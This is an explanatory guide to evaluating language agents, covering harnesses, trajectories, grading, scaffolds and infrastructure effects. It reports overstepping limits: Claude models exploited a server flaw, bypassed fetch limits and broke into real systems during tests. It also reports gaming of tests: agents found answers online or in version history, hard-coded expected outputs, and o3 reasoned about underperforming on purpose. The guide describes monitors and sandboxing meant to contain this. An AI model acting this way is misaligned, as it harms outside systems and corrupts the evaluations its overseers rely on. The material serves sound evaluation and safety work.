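# Evaluating language agents on test sets: running tasks, scoring trajectories, combining results and choosing the number of repeats

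## What is being tested: agents, tasks, runs and trajectories

A language agent is a system in which a language model works through a job in many steps. At each step the model can call a tool, such as a database query, a web browser or a code interpreter, and the result shapes the next step. Companies use such agents to answer customers, repair software and search the web. Evaluators test an agent on a test set, which is a collection of jobs, each with a way of checking the result. The agent attempts every job, often several times. Software records and scores each attempt, and the evaluators combine the scores into a figure for the whole set. Developers and buyers rely on that figure to compare models or decide whether a product is ready.

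### How this differs from testing a model on questions

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists the parts of a question-based test as a prompt, a response and some logic for grading the response. Nothing outside the conversation changes during such a test. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools "in a multi-turn feedback loop" to solve problems such as debugging software.

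*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of agents for fraud and leaks of private data, run by public institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The testers had too few ready-made agent tasks, so they adapted some questions written for chatbots. They changed questions of the form "how can I do this" into the instruction "do this for me", and had to supply the tools for doing it.

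Agent runs are also long. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks, which averaged about 31 tool calls and 426,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each. An early mistake can spoil the rest of a run because each step builds on the state left by earlier ones. If an agent cancels the wrong order, for example, its later steps have to deal with that cancellation.

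When an agent uses tools, what it reports can also differ from what it has done. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Two attempts at the same task also rarely follow the same steps. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Grading every step against an answer key would therefore fail many good attempts, so many agent tests check the end result and don't prescribe the steps.

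Testers of code-writing models used to compare the output with a reference answer, which penalised correct programs that were written differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) instead ran the output against unit tests on 164 programming problems. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% when any one of 100 samples was enough. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used 2,294 real problem reports from 12 software projects and graded the solutions with the projects' own tests. The best model resolved 1.96%. It was not yet an agent, because a search program picked files for it and it wrote a single patch. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a simulated customer and a company policy, and measured how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. By 2025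 evaluators were also sharing the systems that run the tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks through one common system, making 21,730 attempts for about 40,000 dollars. The early scores are now out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, Anthropic reports a rise from 40% to above 80% within one year.

### One refund request, step by step

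A task from τ-bench's online shop illustrates the parts of a test. A customer named Mei Davis has received an order that includes a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle for a refund and exchange the bed and the chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

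The company's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. It also requires the agent to confirm who the customer is, to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

An attempt that goes well could run like this:

1. The customer, played by a second language model with a private instruction, makes both requests.
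2. The agent asks for an email address, or a name and postcode, and uses a tool to find the account.
3. It retrieves the order, checks that the status is "delivered", and looks up the available versions of the bed and the chair.
4. It explains that only one change is possible and gives the two amounts: 54.04 dollars for the return, 41.64 for the exchange.
5. The customer chooses the return. The agent lists the order, the item and the card that will receive the refund, and asks for confirmation.
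6. The customer agrees, and the agent calls the return tool. In the shop's database the order's status changes to "return requested".
7. The customer ends the conversation. A program compares the database with the one correct outcome and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. Everything matches, and the attempt scores 1.

Each part of this process has a name, and most have several.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example | Other names |
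|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A language model together with its scaffold | The shop's assistant | |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools and control loop around the model | The policy text, the shop's tools, the loop that passes tool results back to the model | Agent harness |
| Harness | The evaluation software that starts each task, hosts the agent, records what happens and calls the grader | The program that loads the database and starts the simulated customer | Evaluation harness |
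| Task | One item of the test set: an instruction, a starting state and a way to grade the result | The customer's instruction, the database before the conversation, the correct outcome | Problem, test case, instance |
| Run | One attempt by the agent at one task | Steps 1 to 7, once through | Trial, sample, rollout, episode, epoch |
| Trajectory | The full record of a run | All messages, tool calls, tool results and database changes | Transcript, trace |
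| Grader | Whatever turns a trajectory or its end state into a score: code, a language model acting as judge, or a person | The program in step 7 | |

"Harness" is the most confusing term. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the evaluation software, as the table does. Anthropic calls that software the "evaluation harness" and the scaffold the "agent harness", and some researchers use "harness" alone for the scaffold. No standard exists yet. In its January 2026 draft guide to automated testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked the public which terms the field should standardise.

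The scaffold is part of what the test measures, and the harness is part of how the test measures it, so a score describes the model and scaffold together. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks in two scaffolds, and it solved 63.5% of them in one and about 35% in the other. Reporting either number as the score of "Devstral-2" is incomplete without naming the scaffold.

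### What a trajectory contains

Bjarnason and colleagues define a trajectory as the whole sequence of text that passed through the model: the opening instructions, the model's first response, the environment's reply, the model's second response, and so on to the end. This definition suits their purpose of finding the exact token where two runs diverge.

That text may not be enough for grading. In τ-bench, the agent can see the database only through its tools, and the customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so neither sees the whole run. A complete record therefore needs the changes of state as well as the text. Kirgis and colleagues would add the grader's input, marking instructions and decision, because a wrong score can come from a faulty grader as easily as from a faulty agent.

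The refund example shows why this much detail is useful. Suppose the agent skips the confirmation in step 5 and issues the return as soon as the customer states a preference. The database ends in the same state and the messages contain the same amounts, so the run scores 1 even though the agent broke a rule. Yao and colleagues point out this gap in their grading method, and accept it because the check is fast and objective.

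Three properties therefore need separate names. *Utility* is how far a run achieved what the user wanted, which here means whether Mei Davis got the better of her two options. *Capability* is what the agent can do. Evaluators infer it from the agent's runs, and it is not the same as the agent's score. *Policy compliance* is whether the agent kept to the stated rules throughout a run, whatever the outcome.

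### The success rate behind the scores

A second run of the same task from the same database will probably produce a different conversation, because language models write both sides of it and choose their words partly at random. The second run may therefore fail even if the first succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) set out a simple model of this situation in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

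Chance selects a task *x* from some larger population of tasks. Given that task, the agent produces a trajectory *y*, one of an enormous number of possible trajectories, each with its own probability P(*y* | *x*). The grader then returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The true success rate of the agent on the task is

*p*(*x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*),

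where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. In words, *p*(*x*) is the total probability of the trajectories that the grader would pass. If the grader awards partial credit, the same formula gives an average score.

*p*(*x*) is fixed as long as the agent, the grader and the environment stay the same. An evaluator can't observe it, so they estimate it as *c*/*n* from *c* successes in *n* runs. This estimate can be inaccurate. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 on a task will succeed in all five of five runs about one time in three. For a test set of *M* tasks, *p*ᵢ is the true success rate on task *i* and *c*ᵢ is the number of successes on it.

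These rates vary widely from task to task. Chen and colleagues show three of their programming problems, which a single Codex sample solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. To get reliable rates for each of their retail tasks, Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on every task at least 40 times. They then inspected the tasks with rates at or near zero, in case the instructions were at fault.

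A success rate depends on the agent and the grader as well as the task. Milletarì and Kundu compare a task to a school assignment, which has an intended difficulty but gives different pupils different amounts of trouble. A stricter grader would also lower the rate, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

An agent's score on a population of tasks depends on the mix of tasks in it. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the easier task makes up a quarter of the population, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the two tasks had equal shares, it would be 0.5.

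The model treats runs of a task as independent, which requires the harness to restore the same starting state before each run. It also treats tasks as random draws, although benchmark authors usually write or select them by hand. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that deliberately chosen or closely related tasks may need a different model, and that more runs cannot fix an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

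### A small example: four tasks, twenty runs

In an invented test set small enough to work through by hand, one customer-service agent attempts four tasks (*M* = 4) five times each (*n* = 5). A program grades every run by the final state of the shop's database.

| Task | What the customer wants | Runs | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cancel a pending order | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | Return one item for a refund | 5 | 4 | 1 |
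| C | Return or exchange, whichever saves more | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| D | Correct a wrong address on every pending order | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All tasks | | 20 | 11 | 9 |

A second grader checks the 20 trajectories against the company's policy and marks each run in which the agent broke a rule, for instance by changing an order before the customer agreed. It marks 3 of the 11 successful runs and 2 of the 9 failed ones.

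| Result of the run | Kept to the policy | Broke a rule | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Failure | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| All runs | 15 | 5 | 20 |

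## How a harness runs an agent through a test set

To produce the 20 runs in the customer-service example, a harness gives the agent each of the four tasks five times, always with the same starting database. Most agent tests follow much the same procedure:

```
load the tasks, at a fixed version
for each task, repeat n times:
    create a fresh environment in the task's starting state
    start the simulated user, if the task has one
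    start the agent with the instruction and the tools

    until the agent finishes or hits a limit on steps, time or cost:
        let the agent take one step
        pass back the response from the tool or the user
        add both to the log, with the time and the cost

    log the reason for stopping and the final state
    grade the run and log the score
    delete the environment
combine the scores
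```

The environment is usually a container, an isolated package of files and programs that behaves like a small computer. Docker is widely used to make containers. Epoch AI describes each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, as a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. The harness deletes the environment only after grading, because the grader may need to inspect its contents. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) notes that grading may also need a separate container. A separate container can keep the tests out of the agent's reach.

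### Fresh state, parallel runs and simulated users

In task A of the example, the customer wants to cancel a pending order. If the five runs shared one database, the first successful run would cancel the order and the later runs would find nothing to cancel. Giving each run a fresh copy of the database prevents this. The same applies to files, browser cookies and any notes the agent keeps between sessions.

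Runs that share nothing can happen at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues' HAL, the system behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spreads its runs over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Its software sets up each machine, removes it afterwards and limits how many runs happen at once. The machines should also be alike. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?*, which tests how easily agents can use a programming library, gives every run identical hardware.

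Parallel runs can still affect each other outside their containers. They often share one connection to the model provider, and heavy traffic slows the replies, so a run with a time limit completes fewer steps. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but the company has not measured the effect.

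In conversational tasks, the harness passes messages between the agent and a model that plays the customer. Each run needs a new conversation for both, or the customer model's context would still include details from an earlier run, such as a refund. The simulated customer can also make mistakes, such as giving the wrong postcode or leaving before the agent has finished. When such a mistake makes a run fail, the grader records only the failure and counts it against the agent. Evaluators therefore need to keep the customer's model and prompt fixed when they compare agents.

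### When a run stops

Many runs end when the agent gives an answer or calls a "finish" tool. Limits end the others, since an agent stuck in a loop would otherwise go on spending money. The limits differ a lot between studies, even on similar tasks:

- In *A²E* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, the agent gets 30 turns on the τ-bench family and eight on a web research benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 each task has its own time limit, from 600 to 12,000 seconds.
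- In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 gets 10,800 seconds and no step limit, while tasks in SWE-Bench Pro get at most 500 steps.
- The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since given every task in version 4.0 eight hours.

The type of limit matters as well as its size. A step limit favours scaffolds that pack several commands into one step. A time limit favours fast models and runs on lightly loaded servers. A cost cap allows a different amount of work whenever a provider changes its prices.

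Stopping the clock while an agent waits for shared resources can make time limits fairer. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing programs that find faults in code, counts the time for model responses and tool execution but excludes recorded time spent queuing for the model and for computing power. It also applies limits of 10 to 50 minutes after the fact by cutting off existing trajectories. This takes much less computation than running everything again, although an agent that knew it had ten minutes might have worked differently.

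The harness also needs a rule for runs that hit a limit. It can score them 0 automatically or grade the state the agent left. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, graded the state left by timed-out runs, and 11.8% of those runs passed.

### Pinning versions and keeping a log

To repeat a test, evaluators need the same versions of everything in it, so they "pin" each part to an exact release and don't accept updates. A pinned container may still depend on things outside it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used pinned containers, but its tasks had internet access, and Terminal-Bench (2026) lists nine tasks whose outside dependencies changed after the benchmark was built. Buchanan and colleagues count 12 such tasks out of 89. Evaluators can easily find many of these changes by running each task's reference solution, a known correct answer. If it no longer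 passes, something in the task has probably broken.

The model is harder to keep fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing the model's name. Services that resell access to many providers may also serve copies with different numerical precision under the same name. An evaluator who runs half a test set this week and half next week could therefore test two different agents without knowing it. Recording the provider, the full model name and the date won't prevent this, but it can help the evaluator investigate an unexpected change in score.

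Benchmarks change when maintainers repair faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents before and after repairs to 28 Terminal-Bench tasks. Scores shifted by up to 12 points and some agents moved three places in the ranking, although the overall order stayed similar. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which old results still count. If the first number changes, for example because tasks or time limits have changed, evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade saved runs, and if the third changes, they can keep their results.

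Regrading is possible only if the log holds enough:

| What the log holds | What evaluators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, scaffold, harness, tasks and container; provider and date | Repeat the test and trace a change in the score |
| Limits and hardware settings | Judge whether another result is comparable |
| Every message, tool call and tool result, with times | Look for causes of failure, or apply a shorter time limit afterwards |
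| Tokens and cost of each model call | Compare agents by cost |
| The reason for stopping, with any error message | Separate the agent's failures from the infrastructure's |
| The final state, the grader's input and its decision | Grade the run again with a corrected grader |

### HAL, Inspect and Harbor

Evaluators rarely write a harness from scratch. HAL, an existing harness, requires a scaffold only to provide a function called `run` that accepts a task and returns the agent's responses. The scaffold therefore runs the loop over steps, and the harness doesn't directly control it. HAL records the run by logging calls to the model, and it calculates tokens and costs from those logs in the same way for every provider.

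HAL can run the same agent on a developer's own computer for quick trials, in Docker for light isolation, or on Microsoft Azure virtual machines for large evaluations. It also keeps the benchmark's software separate from the agent's, because older benchmarks often need old versions of programs that conflict with a newer scaffold.

This separation makes it easier to change the scaffold without changing the rest. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, Kapoor and colleagues used both BrowserUse, which automates a browser, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Controlled comparisons used to be rare. Of HAL's nine benchmarks, they found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold.

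The connecting software can also cause faults. HAL uses a library to translate requests into each provider's format, and at first that library did not support GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI also removed a setting from its interface, which broke several scaffolds. Some scaffolds fail silently, so an unnoticed fault can cause a low score.

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a "solver" that attempts the tasks and a "scorer" that grades the attempts. The solver can be a simple prompt or a whole agent, and its tools can run in a Docker container. Evaluators can limit the messages, tokens or time in a run. One time limit counts only working time, excluding waits for a busy model provider. Evaluators can also choose whether an error stops the whole evaluation or only the run where it occurred.

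Harbor, the framework behind current versions of Terminal-Bench, puts more of the setup into the task. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, each task has a settings file that specifies the memory, storage, number of processors, network access rules, and time limits for the agent and the grader. An evaluator can start the benchmark with a single command that names the version, `harbor run -d terminal-bench/terminal-bench@4.0.0`. Anyone who uses the command gets the same tasks and declared limits, but container services differ in how they enforce those limits.

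### When the infrastructure fails

Some runs end through no obvious fault of the agent, such as when the provider has an outage, a login expires or the container crashes. Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27% of the runs in their failure analysis for such reasons. Evaluators can count these runs as failures, exclude them or repeat them, and the choice affects the score.

Suppose that two of the three failed runs of task C in the example ended because the database server crashed. If the evaluator counts those two runs as failures, the agent has 2 successes in 5 runs on task C and averages 55% over the four tasks. If the evaluator excludes them, it has 2 successes in 3 runs and the average rises to 61.7%. If the evaluator reruns them, the average is 55%, 60% or 65%, depending on how many of the new runs succeed.

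More generally, let *q* be the chance that a run of a task crashes and *s* the success rate among runs that don't crash. If crashes count as failures, the measured success rate is (1 − *q*)*s* on average. If crashed runs are excluded, or rerun until they finish without crashing, it is *s* on average. Rerunning takes more compute but keeps the planned number of scored runs.

If crashes happen at random, *s* is the figure the evaluator wants, and counting crashes as failures underestimates the agent's ability. But the agent may have caused the crash, for instance by starting a program that used up all the memory. Excluding or rerunning those runs favors attempts in which the agent chose a method that needed fewer resources, which can overestimate its ability.

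Both situations occur in practice. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with strict memory limits, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, and most of those runs would have failed anyway. With three times the resources, the errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate showed no clear change. Excluding the 5.8% of runs, all scored as failures, would raise a score of 50% to about 53%, and most of that increase would overstate the agent's ability.

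The opposite happened when the Chinese AI company Z.ai repaired the same benchmark's containers, as Buchanan and colleagues recount. Some containers lacked a standard package, so the Claude Code scaffold crashed, and these crashes were counted as failures by the agent. Z.ai reported that environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

An evaluator who can't tell what caused each crash can at least report a range, by counting every crashed run first as a failure and then as a success. In the example, the range is 55% to 65%. If 27% of runs had crashed, it would span 27 points, too wide to compare most agents. Evaluators also need to set a rule for reruns in advance, such as "repeat after a provider outage, at most twice". Otherwise they may search only the failed runs for a reason to rerun them.

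Refusals are different because they are part of the agent's behavior. In *A²E*, one of the two models refused eight network-security tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers removed those tasks for both models, which left 81. This keeps the comparison even, but the score now leaves out a kind of task that would cause trouble for users of the model that refused.

### How the setup moves the score

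The hardware can change what an agent manages to do even when nothing crashes. Anthropic began investigating this because its Terminal-Bench scores did not match those on the public leaderboard. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit above which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for the task, so a brief peak was enough to end a run. The leaderboard's container service allowed such peaks.

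The company then tested six resource settings, from the strict one to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was also solving tasks it could not solve before. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each.

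One Terminal-Bench task, for example, asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, and if the container has too little memory, it crashes during the installation. Others write the calculations themselves with the tools already installed, and succeed with either amount of memory. A tight limit therefore favours economical methods, while a loose one favours agents that make good use of plentiful resources. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the limit separately, but close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

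Changing the scaffold can have a much larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues ran the same OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and with Terminus-2, the benchmark's simpler standard scaffold. With Terminus-2, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower and GPT 5.4 mini about 30 points lower. The largest drop was 29.9 points, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide that cites Buchanan and colleagues' audit.

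Most of that loss occurred because the agents ran out of time. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the original time, the gap closed for GPT 5.4 and shrank to 5 points for the mini model. At the normal limits, more than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout, ranging from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Claude Code. The longer limit is better for measuring what the model can do in Terminus-2, but a user who needs the result within the original time would still be better off with Codex.

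Other comparisons found smaller differences in scores between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance would explain. However, tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday office-style jobs, with 53,100 runs in total. Five scaffolds scored between 42.9% and 45.2%, and the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of scaffold did.

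These results are consistent with the audit, because a slow scaffold loses many points only where time is short, and a large gap for one model can disappear in an average over many. A scaffold may barely affect the score or may lower it by 30 points, so evaluators have to test it on their own tasks, at the limits they intend to use.

There are two approaches to setting those limits. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues allowed at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution needed, and otherwise stayed close to the task writers' intentions. The maintainers of version 4.0 instead looked for limits generous enough not to affect the results, and settled on eight hours. Leading models now rarely time out, but the score barely reflects differences in efficiency. In the leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

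### Isolation as a safety matter

Isolation also protects the outside world from the agent. Deleting a container undoes what the agent did inside it, but the harness can't take back a form the agent sent to a real website.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) examines this problem. During tests and work inside the company, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and informed the agencies.

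According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of the cases followed a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of these failures. It has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

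More serious incidents had already come to light in the summer. In cybersecurity tests made by an outside partner, Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later concluded that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents. It also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

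Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for partners who run such tests, and the company follows them internally. They add several steps to the run loop:

- Before an evaluation, evaluators check that the container has no connection except to the model's own interface, and keep the access keys outside it. They also let the model try to escape, under close human supervision, to find weaknesses.
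- They confirm that each task has a solution. An agent with an impossible task often looks for a way around it, which may lead outside the test.
- The prompt gives boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that there *is* no access may turn out to be false, as it did in the summer.
- During the run, a monitor that knows the boundaries watches the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent crosses a boundary, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

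The monitor can also stop a run, so the log has to record when this happens and the grading rules have to cover it. Cutting the internet connection affects what a test can measure. Evaluators can test web agents on copies of websites, which are safer and stay the same between runs, but an agent that does well on a copy may still struggle when the real site changes.

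## Utility and capability: grading the outcome and what it shows

People use an agent's scores to judge its utility or its capability, and the same score can be good evidence of one and poor evidence of the other. A shop that wants to buy the agent needs to know its utility, meaning whether the shop's customers will get what they ask for. A researcher comparing models, or a safety team worried about misuse, needs to know its capability, meaning what the agent can do.

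### Telling the two apart

Utility is the value of a single run to a particular user. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the utility of trajectory *y* on task *x*, from 0 for no value to 1 for everything the user wanted. The grader's score *r*(*x*, *y*) is a measurement of *u* and can be wrong.

Capability is a property of the agent and depends on the conditions. A complete description of a capability includes the kind of task, the tools and resources, and the success rate: "With a command line, no internet access and one hour, this agent repairs faults of this kind at least 80% of the time."

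If an agent finds the answer to its task online, a user who only wanted the answer may get full utility, but the run is poor evidence that the agent could have worked the answer out. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found the secret strings for their hacking challenges in blog posts. Those runs provide almost no evidence of hacking ability, and a real target would have no such blog post. If the task had been to research a question on the web, however, searching would have been the skill under test. Evaluators therefore have to specify which capability they are testing before they can decide what counts as cheating.

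An agent may also do the work correctly but fail a formatting check, for instance by saving the result under the wrong file name. If the instruction gave the name and another program needs the file, the user gets little from the run, even though the agent has the main skill. If the instruction never mentioned the name, the test is at fault.

An agent that succeeds once in ten runs has shown that it can do the task, but how useful that is depends on how the agent will be used. A programmer with good tests can make ten attempts and keep the one that works, while a customer who contacts a shop's agent once will usually not get what they need. For a safety team testing whether the agent can break into a server, one success in ten may be enough to worry about, because an attacker can keep trying.

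A run that hits a time limit has no utility for someone who needed the result by then. What it shows about capability depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight token budget in a test of cyberattacks. If the benchmark is meant to measure skill at cyberattacks in general, the budget distorts the score. If it is meant to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is correct, but it may not predict performance under a larger budget. In some cybersecurity tests, each tenfold increase in tokens kept improving performance by about the same amount, so evaluators can't always find a budget beyond which more tokens make no difference.

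When nearly every run fails, evaluators can estimate capability by measuring how much help an agent needs to succeed. In *TRACE*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave web research agents the opening part of a known solution and looked for the smallest part that would raise the success rate to a target such as 90%. On their hardest tasks, the agents AgentFounder-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved 4% without help, but AgentFounder needed 22% of the solution on average and DeepSeek needed 35%. The method can distinguish between agents with the same unaided success rate, but it requires a worked solution for every task and new runs at every level of help.

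### From a score to a capability

Reading a score as a capability takes several premises, and evaluators have found exceptions to all of them:

1. *The task is well specified.* The instruction, the starting state and the tools should settle what counts as success. OpenAI points out that the problem reports behind many coding tasks came out of long discussions between developers, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. An agent can then fail for choosing a sensible reading that the test writer didn't have in mind. Kirgis and colleagues also traced many failures on τ-bench's airline tasks to errors in the tasks.
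2. *The grader is correct.* In two cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly narrow answer ranges in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
3. *The agent took no shortcut.* At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% over a weekend on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, explain that the team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. The task containers still held the projects' version history, where an agent could look up later code.
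4. *No artificial obstacle stopped the agent.* In some tests that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of all failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. Refusals are another obstacle, since graders usually score them as failures.
5. *The agent tried.* Evaluators often leave this premise unstated. OpenAI's model o3 once reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly on purpose, because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

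Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reduce the matter to two conditions in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. *Task validity* means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the capability in question. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The premise that the grader is correct concerns outcome validity, and most of the other premises concern task validity. They found that many agent benchmarks had faults in task setup or scoring.

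Shortcuts and lenient graders raise a score, while obstacles and strict graders lower it. These errors can cancel out, so a plausible total doesn't show that a benchmark is sound. A success with no shortcut in its trajectory proves that the agent can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure is weaker evidence because it could come from the agent, the task, the tools, the limits or the grader.

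### Five kinds of grader

A grader can score a failed run as a success (a *false pass*) or a successful run as a failure (a *false failure*).

τ-bench's database check grades an agent by the final state of the database. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) reports that the grader for WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, similarly replays the agent's actions and compares the resulting state with the expected one.

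False passes occur when an agent can reach the right final state without behaving correctly. If the correct response to a forbidden request is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing may pass. The comparison also misses changes that the agent later reverses. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents on jobs such as travel and office work, an agent changed a protected item and changed it back in the next step. Any change broke the rules, but a scorer that checked only the final state missed it. False failures occur when a task has more than one right outcome. If a customer doesn't mind whether a refund goes to her card or her gift card, a grader whose answer key lists only one will fail an agent that chooses the other.

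Unit tests like those in SWE-bench are objective, but they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Code can pass and still break another part of the program, and some agents have passed by writing the expected answers directly into the code. Tests can also fail a different solution that works equally well. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may require details that the problem report never mentioned.

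**Answer matching.** A program compares the agent's answer with a stored one, either exactly or with some tolerance. In the refund task, for example, it searches the answer for two dollar amounts. An agent that gave both amounts but attached them to the wrong options would pass this part of the check, and one that wrote "54 dollars and 4 cents" would fail it.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, use tolerant matching for web research because facts online change. They look for names anywhere in the answer and accept quantities within a range. Tolerant matching fails fewer correct answers but passes more wrong ones, and the grading can be poor. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a measured agreement of κ = 0.049 for this kind of text search on one benchmark. A κ of 0 is the agreement expected from chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The search program would still return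 the same result every time, so a grader's consistency doesn't show that it is right.

**Rubrics.** For open-ended work such as a financial report, experts write a list of things a good result must contain or avoid. The grader for Finance-Agent, another benchmark in *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization*, has a model check a list of *K* items and gives the score

*s* = (1/*K*) Σ *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is 1 if the answer passes item *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Some items ask whether a correct statement is present, and others ask whether the answer contradicts a known fact. An empty answer contradicts nothing and would pass every item of the second type, so the grader needs a special rule that gives empty answers zero. A short, vague answer could still collect those points. False failures often come from items that the agent could not have inferred from its instruction.

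**Language-model judges.** A language model can apply a rubric, or compare a result with a reference, where no program could. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) needed a judge because its 101 tasks use live services whose answers change, such as lists of open software issues or rental flats. For each task, a reference agent follows a checked plan while the tested agent works on its own. The judge then compares the two results, which largely avoids the problem of outdated answers. However, GPT-4.1 was the judge, the reference agent and one of the 18 models under test. A model that misreads a tool's output as the reference agent might repeat the mistake as the judge.

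Scale AI says that judges typically over-credit work, giving confident scores to what they could not verify. It finds that coded checks fail good work on the points they cover and pass everything else unchecked. To address both problems, it starts from a rubric written by people, turns every item that code can check accurately into code, and leaves the rest to a judge whose inputs a human expert has verified.

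### Testing the grader before the agent

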